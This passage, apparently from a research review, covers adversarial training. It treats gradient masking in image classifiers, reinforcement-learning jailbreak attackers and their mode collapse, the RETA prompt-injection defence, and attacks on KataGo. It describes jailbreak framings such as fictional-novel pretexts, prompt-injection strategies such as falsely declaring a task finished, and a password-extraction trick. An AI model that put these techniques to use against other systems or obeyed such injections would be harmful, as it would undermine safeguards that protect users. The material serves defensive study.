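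A defence trained against several attack types can also miss combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh built an attacker that mixes a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller $L_\infty$ change. Against networks trained on both types, the mixture reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

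Results on larger images are also mixed. Kang and colleagues trained jointly against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, which took twice the computation of $L_2$ training but raised the average score for unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against one of the five attack types, picked at random at each step. It withstood all five on 0.9% of images, compared with 12.3% for $L_2$ training alone. Training against more attacks can improve a defence, but the gain depends on which attacks the developer adds and how training uses them.

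### What a generator network can produce

The attacker's architecture limits which of the permitted changes it produces. A gradient attack starts a new search for each image, while a learned generator trains once and then produces each change in a single pass through a neural network.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced AdvGAN, a well-known generator of this kind. The generator network $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$, giving the altered image $x + G(x)$. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the altered image fools both the target classifier and the discriminator. The paper reports that AdvGAN succeeded more often against defended classifiers than competing methods did, and proposes using the generator to improve adversarial training. The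 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that those results may not hold in broader comparisons with other attacks and defences.

A generator that receives only the image is deterministic, so as long as its weights stay the same, it produces the same change for a given image every time. If that change fails, running the generator again will not produce a different one, so the attacker has only one attack on that image at that point in training.

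Outputs can vary more if the generator also receives random inputs. Suppose it takes $k$ noise variables $z$ and outputs $G(x,z)$. If $G$ is smooth, a small change $dz$ in the noise changes the output by approximately $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the noise. With 100 noise variables and 3,072 pixel values, $J$ has 3,072 rows and 100 columns, so from any starting point the output can move in at most 100 independent directions. The possible outputs for one image therefore form a set with at most 100 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, just as two noise variables could trace out at most a surface in three-dimensional space.

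*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) makes this argument about image generators in general. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the output, the set of possible outputs has measure zero, meaning it takes up no volume in the larger space. The paper warns that this is harder to prove than it looks, because few inputs do not guarantee a low-dimensional output. For example, a continuous but extremely jagged curve can fill a whole square, so the argument needs an assumption such as smoothness. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) applies the argument to images of 64 by 64 pixels, where 100 noise variables control the colours of 4,096 pixels.

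On average, the 100 directions available to the generator account for 100/3,072, or about 3.3%, of the squared length of a random direction in the space of 3,072 pixel values. The generator therefore cannot make most small adjustments to an attack, even when the threat model permits them.

A generator's possible attacks can include the ones that matter even if they form a surface with zero volume. The successful attacks on an image often fill a whole region, and the generator needs to reach only one point in it. A surface with many folds can also pass close to many points, much as a long thread can wind through every part of a room, and the surface moves whenever training updates the generator. The dimension argument shows that a generator lacks variety around any given attack, but a developer can find out whether the generator's best attack is weak only by comparing it with other methods.

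A gradient attack with a random start draws a random number for each pixel value, so its starting points fill the ball, although its end points may vary much less. The calculation does not apply directly to language models, because they choose among separate words rather than points in a continuous space.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) warn in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that when a generator is trained against a defender, either network may overpower the other, so the generator's power probably needs careful tuning. They had already found a similar failure with a much simpler attacker.

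### When the search misses available attacks

A search method can miss an attack even if the defender has never trained against that method. Engstrom and colleagues also looked for harmful rotations and shifts with 200 gradient steps. Against the digit classifier trained in an $L_\infty$ ball, this search left accuracy at 81.23%. Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered it to 51.18%, and checking all 775 combinations lowered it to 1.20%. All three methods had the same permitted moves, but the gradient search did badly because the loss has flat areas and many low peaks where a search that only moves uphill gets stuck.

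Adversarial training can make this problem worse, because the defender's weights determine the shape of the loss that the attacker searches. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which works well if the loss rises roughly linearly. Training can reduce the loss under this attack either by making the classifier correct throughout the ball or by bending the loss close to each image so that the gradient points in an unhelpful direction.

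Suppose an image has one pixel, which the attacker may raise or lower by up to 1. The classifier makes an error whenever the pixel rises by more than 0.5. If the loss increases slightly when the pixel is lowered, the one-step attacker lowers it by 1 and fails. The classifier then resists that attacker every time, but an attacker who tried both directions would always succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum of the training objective. If $\delta_1$ is the change that the one-step attack produces, the defender satisfies:

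$$L(\theta,x+\delta_1,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Training reduces the loss on the left-hand side, but the developer wants to reduce the loss on the right-hand side. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful for finding attacks that still exist.

They found evidence of it in a large ImageNet classifier trained against one-step attacks. On an undefended classifier of the same design, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack, compared with only 7% on the trained classifier. The trained classifier's gradients had become misleading. They had not disappeared, since their average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the undefended classifier.

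A transfer test confirmed the problem. One-step attacks computed on the trained classifier caused errors on 26.6% of images, while those computed on a different, undefended classifier and then applied to the trained one caused errors on 36.3%. Normally, an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. One remedy was to add attacks computed on other, unchanging models to the training data, because training cannot weaken those attacks by reshaping the classifier's own loss.

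A defender may also exploit one-step attacks through what *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) calls "label leaking". The attack program uses the correct label to compute the change, and the defender learns to infer the label from that change.

Defences other than adversarial training also relied on gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on a kind of gradient masking, and the paper developed attacks to get around it.

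Researchers took several warning signs from that paper. A defence is suspect if one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, if attacks copied from another model beat attacks with full access, or if random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses. Attacks should also become more successful as the ball grows, and should always succeed when the attacker may make any change. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) ran these checks on its own defence. Accuracy was 76.81% under a one-step attack, 70.13% under attacks copied from another model and 44.83% under a 40-step attack, which is the expected order. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these checks do not catch every case of masking.

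### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can appear suddenly during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) followed a network as it trained on CIFAR10 against one-step attacks. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped while accuracy under a ten-step attack dropped sharply, a pattern researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

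This failure differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and worse on new data. Here, accuracy under the one-step attack rose on both the training images and the test images. A developer who tested the model on new images but with the same attack would have concluded that the defence had improved.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed how much a defence depends on details of the attacker. They trained networks on CIFAR10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and tested them with a much stronger search, which took 50 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points.

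| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks with 0.00% perform normally on unaltered images. Their training attacks nearly always shifted each pixel value by the full 8/255. A step of 8/255 from the original image lands exactly on that limit. A step of 16/255 from anywhere in the ball reaches or passes the edge, and the program then moves the value back to the limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that these networks overfitted to a restricted version of the threat model. Smaller steps from a random start also produce changes inside the ball,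 and networks trained on those kept most of the robustness that seven-step training gave.

The table also shows that training against a weak attacker does not always produce a weak defence. A one-step attack with a random start is a poor way to find the worst change, yet training against it gave 44% to 46% accuracy under an attack that took hundreds of steps. This training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step training with the same speed-ups. A developer who uses one-step training needs to monitor the defence with a stronger attack, because the training loss does not show when catastrophic overfitting begins.

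Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, attribute it to an imbalance between the attacker's and defender's optimisation steps. The title of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) suggests a different explanation.

### What multi-step attacks achieved

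Gradient masking is a serious objection to training against a weak search, but it does not show that adversarial training fails in general. Training with multi-step attacks, optimised against the current defender throughout, produced robustness that held up against a stronger search. In the table above, the network trained with seven-step attacks still classified about half the images correctly under a search with 50 steps and ten restarts, although the stronger search did find more attacks.

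There is also direct evidence that multi-step training usually avoids gradient masking within the perturbation ball used in training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the loss under one-step and multi-step attacks during training. A large gap opened during one-step training as the network began to mask its gradients, but the gap stayed small throughout multi-step training.

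Wong and colleagues list a series of defences that stronger attacks had defeated, and note that multi-step adversarial training was still holding up in 2020. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise reports good benchmark results but no formal guarantee, which would require a certified defence. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes multi-step training as having become the leading defence against gradient-based attacks.

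Engstrom and colleagues point to a feature of the loss that helps explain this success. When the attacker changes pixels within a norm ball, different searches tend to reach peaks of similar height, so a program that finds any one of them has probably found something close to the worst case. The search may still miss most of the ball, but the attacks it misses are not much more harmful than those it finds. For rotations and shifts, the peaks vary widely in height, so a peak found by gradient search may be far below the worst case.

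The defence protects against the changes permitted in training, up to the size limit used there. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a limit of 0.3, can be expected to do badly against larger changes. Retraining it with higher limits did not work. Weakness against larger changes is a modest criticism, since changes of that size are plainly visible.

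Multi-step training can also fail when the permitted set includes several norms. Tramèr and Boneh found that their digit classifiers had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels are black (value 0), and an $L_\infty$ attacker limited to 0.3 cannot raise them past the threshold. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels well above it and cause errors. But a tiny increase from 0 does not change the classifier's output, so the gradient at those pixels is zero and a gradient-based search leaves them unchanged.

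Networks trained against multi-step attacks in all three norms also learned to obstruct gradient-based attacks. They resisted $L_\infty$ attacks and appeared to resist $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, but their accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included attacks that do not use gradients. The training objective favoured this result, because a network trained only against $L_\infty$ attacks had a lower loss under gradient-based $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks than networks trained specifically to resist them, although only the latter withstood stronger attacks.

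## Limits set by the attacker's starting model and reward

A language-model attacker starts training with the tendencies of an existing model, and its reward determines which of those tendencies grow stronger. The starting model and the reward therefore both affect which attacks it finds.

### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used a typical procedure in which the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 messages for each harmful request, each intended to get the defender to fulfil it. The defender answered each message, and a judge model gave the attack a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each iteration covered 96 requests, for a total of 1,536 attacks.

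The training program then compared each attack with the other attacks on the same request:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attack's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the words of the successful attacks more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and Bullwinkel and colleagues also use it.

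The training objective also penalises moving away from the starting model. Without this penalty, a model can drift into producing odd text that happens to earn rewards.

### The pull of the starting model

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the starting model writes attack $a$, let $\pi(a)$ be the trained attacker's probability, and let $r(a)$ be the attack's average reward. In its simplest form, training maximises:

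$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best attacker, define:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r(a)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives:

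$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The first term is the same for every attacker. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best attacker is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting model writes attack A half the time and attack B once in a thousand attempts. Both always succeed, and everything else it writes fails. With $\beta=0.1$, the best attacker writes A 99.8% of the time and B 0.2% of the time. B is twice as common as before, but A is still 500 times as likely as B because the formula multiplies both starting probabilities by the same number. An attack with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however well it would work.

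A rare attack can become more likely than a common one if it succeeds more often. For B to overtake A, its average reward must be higher by at least $\beta\ln 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. The required gap is 0.62 when $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their attacker, and 0.03 when $\beta$ is 0.005, the weight Tava used. Both training procedures only approximate the formula, because they rescale the rewards and stop after a limited number of steps.

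An attack's starting probability is rarely exactly zero. With $\beta=0.005$, the formula multiplies the probability of a successful attack, relative to a failing one, by more than $10^{86}$, so such a weak penalty would hardly hold back even an extremely rare attack. The practical obstacle is that the attacker has to write the attack before training can reward it. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 training attacks, so an attack whose probability stayed at one in a million would probably never have appeared.

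### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things the starting model would not do. The debate is mostly about mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models solved more problems in a single attempt, but that their starting models solved more when both had many attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues that training mostly shifts probability among solutions the starting model could already produce, and can lose some of them. *ProRL* (2025) reports that models trained for longer solved problems their starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

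The formula for $\pi^*$ supports the first view, but it describes only where training ends. The attacker generates each new batch with its current weights, so an early change can make a later discovery more likely. Suppose an attack needs two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. At first, the attacker will write both together about once in a million attempts. If the first step alone earns some reward, training can make it common, and the attacker will then write both about once in a thousand attempts. Training can't reinforce the first step this way if only the complete attack earns a reward.

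Bullwinkel and colleagues greatly increased one attacker's success rate by training it. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on none of the test requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and on 0.5% of those from another list, HarmBench. After training, it succeeded on 79.1% and 71.0% respectively. Aligned reasoning models often identified the task as adversarial and censored their own output, so the researchers added a reward that penalised self-censorship. A test of the untrained model would have badly underestimated the trained attacker's success rate. However, the result does not settle the dispute, because the untrained model might have succeeded more often with thousands of attempts at each request.

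Feedback can also widen the range of attacks a model finds without changing its weights. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) used a game called Gandalf, in which the attacker tries to extract a secret password from a language model whose defences get stricter at each level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attacks per run. Each attack was a short program containing a message and a method for reading the password from the reply. In the unguided version, Claude saw an earlier attack and wrote another without being told how well any attack had worked. In three guided versions, it also saw scores and the first level its attacks had failed to beat.

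Levels 5 and 6 screen incoming messages for attempts to get the password. The unguided version's median win rate was 0% on both, while the guided versions won 95% to 100% of games on level 5 and 60% to 90% on level 6. In one successful attack, the attacker claimed to have misheard a nonsense word and asked what it might have been, and the defending model suggested the password. The same attacker model wrote the attacks in every version, so 300 unguided attempts did not show what it could write with feedback.

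Guided search had a wider reach, but no version beat level 7, which combines the defences of levels 3 to 6. Dharna and colleagues explain that the model would have needed to see the right partial solutions together and combine them without breaking any.

### Attackers weaker than their targets

The starting model's capability also matters. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models in 2025. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the same holds in adversarial training, a small attacker could stop finding weaknesses in a large defender while many remain.

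Training against the target can make up for much of an attacker's disadvantage in capability. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B against the much more capable GPT-4.1. The attacker's success rate on AdvBench requests rose from 15.8% to 72.5% with a single message, and from 27.5% to 90.0% in conversations of up to five turns. Removing an attacker's tendency to refuse was much less effective. One version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B modified in this way succeeded on only 22.5% of requests with a single message, compared with 79.1% for the same model after attack training.

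The attacker's size may also affect the defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one defender against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and another against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The defender trained against the larger attacker had lower attack success rates on all four safety tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, the rate was 21.2%, compared with 31.7% for the other defender. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people have shared online, it was 24.0%, compared with 25.7%. The researchers ran each pairing only once, and repeated runs of their full method had a standard deviation of between five and six percentage points on both tests. The difference on DAN could easily be chance, but the one on WildJailbreak is less likely to be.

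### Why a success-only reward causes mode collapse

In mode collapse, a trained attacker's output narrows to a few kinds of attack. In the example above, the best attacker under the KL penalty kept the ratio of A to B at 500 to 1. Actual training can make the imbalance much worse.

In a batch of 1,536 attacks, the starting model would write A about 768 times and B once or twice. GRPO gives a successful B the same score as a successful A for the same request, so A gets hundreds of times as many updates in its favour.

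A simple model shows the effect. Give each attack its own adjustable score, and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Ignoring the penalty, a gradient step changes the score of attack $a$ by an amount proportional to:

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr)$$

The average reward is 0.501 at the start, so the score rises by about 0.25 for A but only 0.0005 for B. With a step size of 1, one step raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 500 to about 641. As A becomes more likely, the average reward approaches 1 and the updates shrink to almost nothing. By then, B may be too rare to appear, and the reward does nothing to bring it back. In a language model, attacks share weights, so training on A also makes similar wording more likely.

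Perez and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2022. When they weakened the KL penalty, more of their attacker's questions drew offensive replies, but the questions became less varied. Many were about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported mode collapse in AdvGRPO, their method for training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker came to present almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Its reward depended on success and on the judge's scores for whether the message was coherent, stayed on the requested topic and followed the assigned strategy. None of these scores favoured an attack for being different from the others.

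They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word or word fragment is. The first added a bonus for unpredictability in the opening five tokens. A large bonus made the text incoherent. A smaller one varied the setting (a documentary, a screenplay, a training course), but the attacker still placed each request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Its success rate also fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The second remedy rebalanced the updates to keep entropy steady. It barely changed the success rate and did not eliminate the novels.

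Mode collapse affects some methods more than others. Wallace and colleagues saw it when they trained GPT-Red against a single defender, but the Self-RedTeam paper reports that its method, which also uses co-training, produces diverse attacks.

### Where the narrowing begins

To measure the loss of variety, Tava used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts usually have similar numbers. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is:

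$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava tested the attacker on 26 requests kept out of training, with eight attacks on each.

In the first study, three co-training runs against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Hypothetical framing, such as a story or thought experiment, made up 14.4% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63.2% in the last three. In two runs, the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's before they lost variety.

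Attacks also grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR still fell, but by less, to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava decided to stop training after seeing ADR fall clearly below 0.75 in all three runs, and choosing the stopping point this way may exaggerate the result. The study also used only one judge and one embedding model.

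The first study could not show what caused the narrowing, so *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three versions of the training.

| Version | ADR after 12 iterations | ADR after 24 iterations | Successful attacks after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both train | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67.3% |
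| Both train, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53.4% |

The attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner when the defender never changed. A changing defender therefore delayed the narrowing but did not cause it, which rules out the explanation that the defender had learned to block all but a few attacks. Halving the learning rate delayed the narrowing further, though part of that delay may reflect slower learning, because the attacker was also less successful.

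Other measurements suggested that the reward narrowed the range of attacks. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of valid attacks. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. By the end of the run in which both models trained normally, 83% to 88% of valid training attacks began with the same four words.

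These results fit the explanation that training concentrates on attacks that already work, but they do not prove it. Tava did not test a different reward, or measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, kinds of attack that were especially common among the successes were only slightly more likely to become more common in the next iteration, and in one run they were no more likely to. Tava also ran each version only once. The first two versions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. Each defender update was small, so training the defender more heavily might have had a different effect.

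### Three ways to measure diversity

The simplest measures compare exact sequences of words. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as new only if its similarity to every earlier successful attack, measured by shared word pairs, is below a threshold. This removes near-copies, but a paraphrase can pass as new. In Tava's second study, attacks on the same request shared few three-word sequences both before and after training. That measure stayed within 4% of its initial value in every version, while the average distance between embeddings fell by almost half in two of them.

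Embedding measures are less sensitive to exact wording. Hu and colleagues group the embeddings of 1,000 successful attacks into topics and count the topics, but an attacker could get a high score by using the same thriller framing for a hundred topics. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar problem. Their entropy bonus improved both a string measure and an embedding measure, but the attacks still relied on a narrow set of strategies.

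A strategy measure compares how attacks work. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, but someone has to decide what counts as a different strategy. Tava automatically sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. In one run, the mix of families became more even while the attacks within each family became more alike, so a measure based only on the family labels would have shown diversity increasing.

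Hu and colleagues point out that diversity also trades off against success rate when computing power is limited, because a developer can get a high rate by repeating one very effective strategy. They counter this partly by removing near-duplicates from the attacker's training data, so that the most common successful attacks do not dominate it.

### Training a defender on narrow attacks

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how training on narrow attacks affects a defence. They trained an agent based on Qwen3-4B to resist prompt injections, using standard templates and attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with GRPO. The RL-Hammer attacks were concentrated on two templates. The attack success rate on InjecAgent, a family of injections kept out of training, rose from 25.7% before training to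 30.7% afterwards.

This result was for only one family. Across all five held-out families, the average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped. Two of the five share their names with the templates that dominated the generated attacks, which may account for some of that improvement. The comparison is between the agent before and after all of its training, so it does not separate the effect of the RL-Hammer attacks from that of the standard templates. Genetic Search, an adaptive attack, still succeeded in 40.0% of cases after training, down from 57.5%.

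### RETA's strategy dictionary

The same paper introduces RETA, a defence whose attacker gets extra reward for using unfamiliar strategies. A language model writes a short description of how each injection works. One strategy is to claim that the current task is finished and then issue new instructions. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

RETA converts each description into an embedding and learns a dictionary of basic strategies, called primitives, that can be combined to approximate the descriptions. If $x$ is the embedding of a new description and the columns of $V$ are the primitives, the program looks for weights $z$ that minimise:

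$$\tfrac12\|x-Vz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures how badly the combination fits the new description. The second favours using only a few primitives. A judge model then reads the descriptions of the most important primitives and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the injection. If the rating is $s$, the diversity reward is:

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{s-1}{4}$$

A fully explained injection gets 0 and a completely unexplained one gets 1. The program relearns the dictionary every 50 training steps, adding successful injections that scored 1 or 2, so a new strategy earns less once it is familiar.

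In the earlier example with A and B, a novelty bonus could reverse the 500 to 1 ratio if it exceeded $6.2\beta$. But the attacker would still have to write B at least once before training could reward it. RETA's attacker therefore first learns from examples of six simple kinds of injection, which gives it a wider initial range of attacks.

To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without it for five phases of 50 steps each. After each phase, they trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on ChatInject, an attack family excluded from that training. They also measured how well a fixed dictionary of earlier strategies explained the new attacks. A lower score means the attacks are less familiar.

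| Attacker | Familiarity, first phase | Familiarity, last phase | ChatInject success, first phase | ChatInject success, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| With diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The attacks became less familiar when the reward was used and more familiar when it was not. The effect on the defence is less clear. In the run with the reward, the attacks' success rate fell by 30 percentage points, but it started much higher and ended where the run without the reward had begun. The fairest comparison is between the last phases of the two runs, where the advantage was five points.

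### RETA's final results

In the full method, the attacker trains against an undefended model, and the defender then learns from every successful injection. The defender writes out its reasoning before using a tool. It has to identify any text that tries to redirect it and check that its next action follows from the user's request alone. It is rewarded for resisting the injection, completing the user's task and reasoning soundly.

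The table shows the results for different versions of the defence on Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Success of held-out fixed attacks | Success of Genetic Search | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Trained on generated attacks | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.90% | 7.50% | 60.8% |

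Generated attacks made a large difference, and the reasoning and combined rewards added to it. But the second and third rows differ in their entire set of training attacks, so comparing them does not show how much of the gain came from the diversity reward.

Six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA an average of 2.92% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. The rates against MetaSecAlign, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison, were 12.5% and 5.00%. He et al. tested each attack on only 40 cases per model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable. RETA's advantage on Llama is therefore three cases out of 240. Its advantage on Qwen is a more convincing 23 cases, but under adaptive attack the agent with RETA completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

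Some of the remaining failures had little to do with unfamiliar strategies. In several cases, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. RETA's training set contains only injections that worked against the undefended model, so even with the diversity reward it leaves out any that would work only against the trained defender.

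## Go programs defended against known attacks

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when this research began, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training opponent was always about as strong as it was and chose moves in the same way. Despite its superhuman strength, KataGo lost to an attack that this opponent never used. Its developer and outside researchers then tried to train the weakness away, and researchers trained new attackers against each repaired version.

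### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this look-ahead in visits per move, and they estimate that the December 2023 version of KataGo was already superhuman with 64 visits.

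In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect the weights.

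The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Repeating the same kind of training against the patched program produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack.

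In a cyclic attack, the attacker first builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

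The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo but did not make it safe. The attack still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player that even amateurs beat, so KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents gave little indication of how badly it could lose. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

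### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo playing at only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues continued training the attacker against defended versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later versions. They report that this kind of fine-tuning raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, but they don't give a visit count for that result. At 4,096 visits, their fine-tuned attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. It still used a cyclic attack, with a different arrangement of stones inside the ring.

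The researchers also found a different kind of attack, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The attacker has arranged the stones so that this recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the attacker's groups that had seemed lost then survives. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

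In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which lured KataGo into making a larger, elongated ring. This attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

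### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-made positions covered only attacks that people had already noticed, and they made up a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ran the nine rounds of retraining mentioned earlier, which they call iterated adversarial training. They started with a 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. A new attacker, starting from the previous one, then trained against the improved defender.

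The procedure worked against the attackers it included. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker in its training. The final defender probably kept its resistance to the earlier attackers because its training data still included games from every previous round. It paid a small price in ordinary play, where it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. (Elo is a rating scale on which a gap of that size means winning about 35% of games.)

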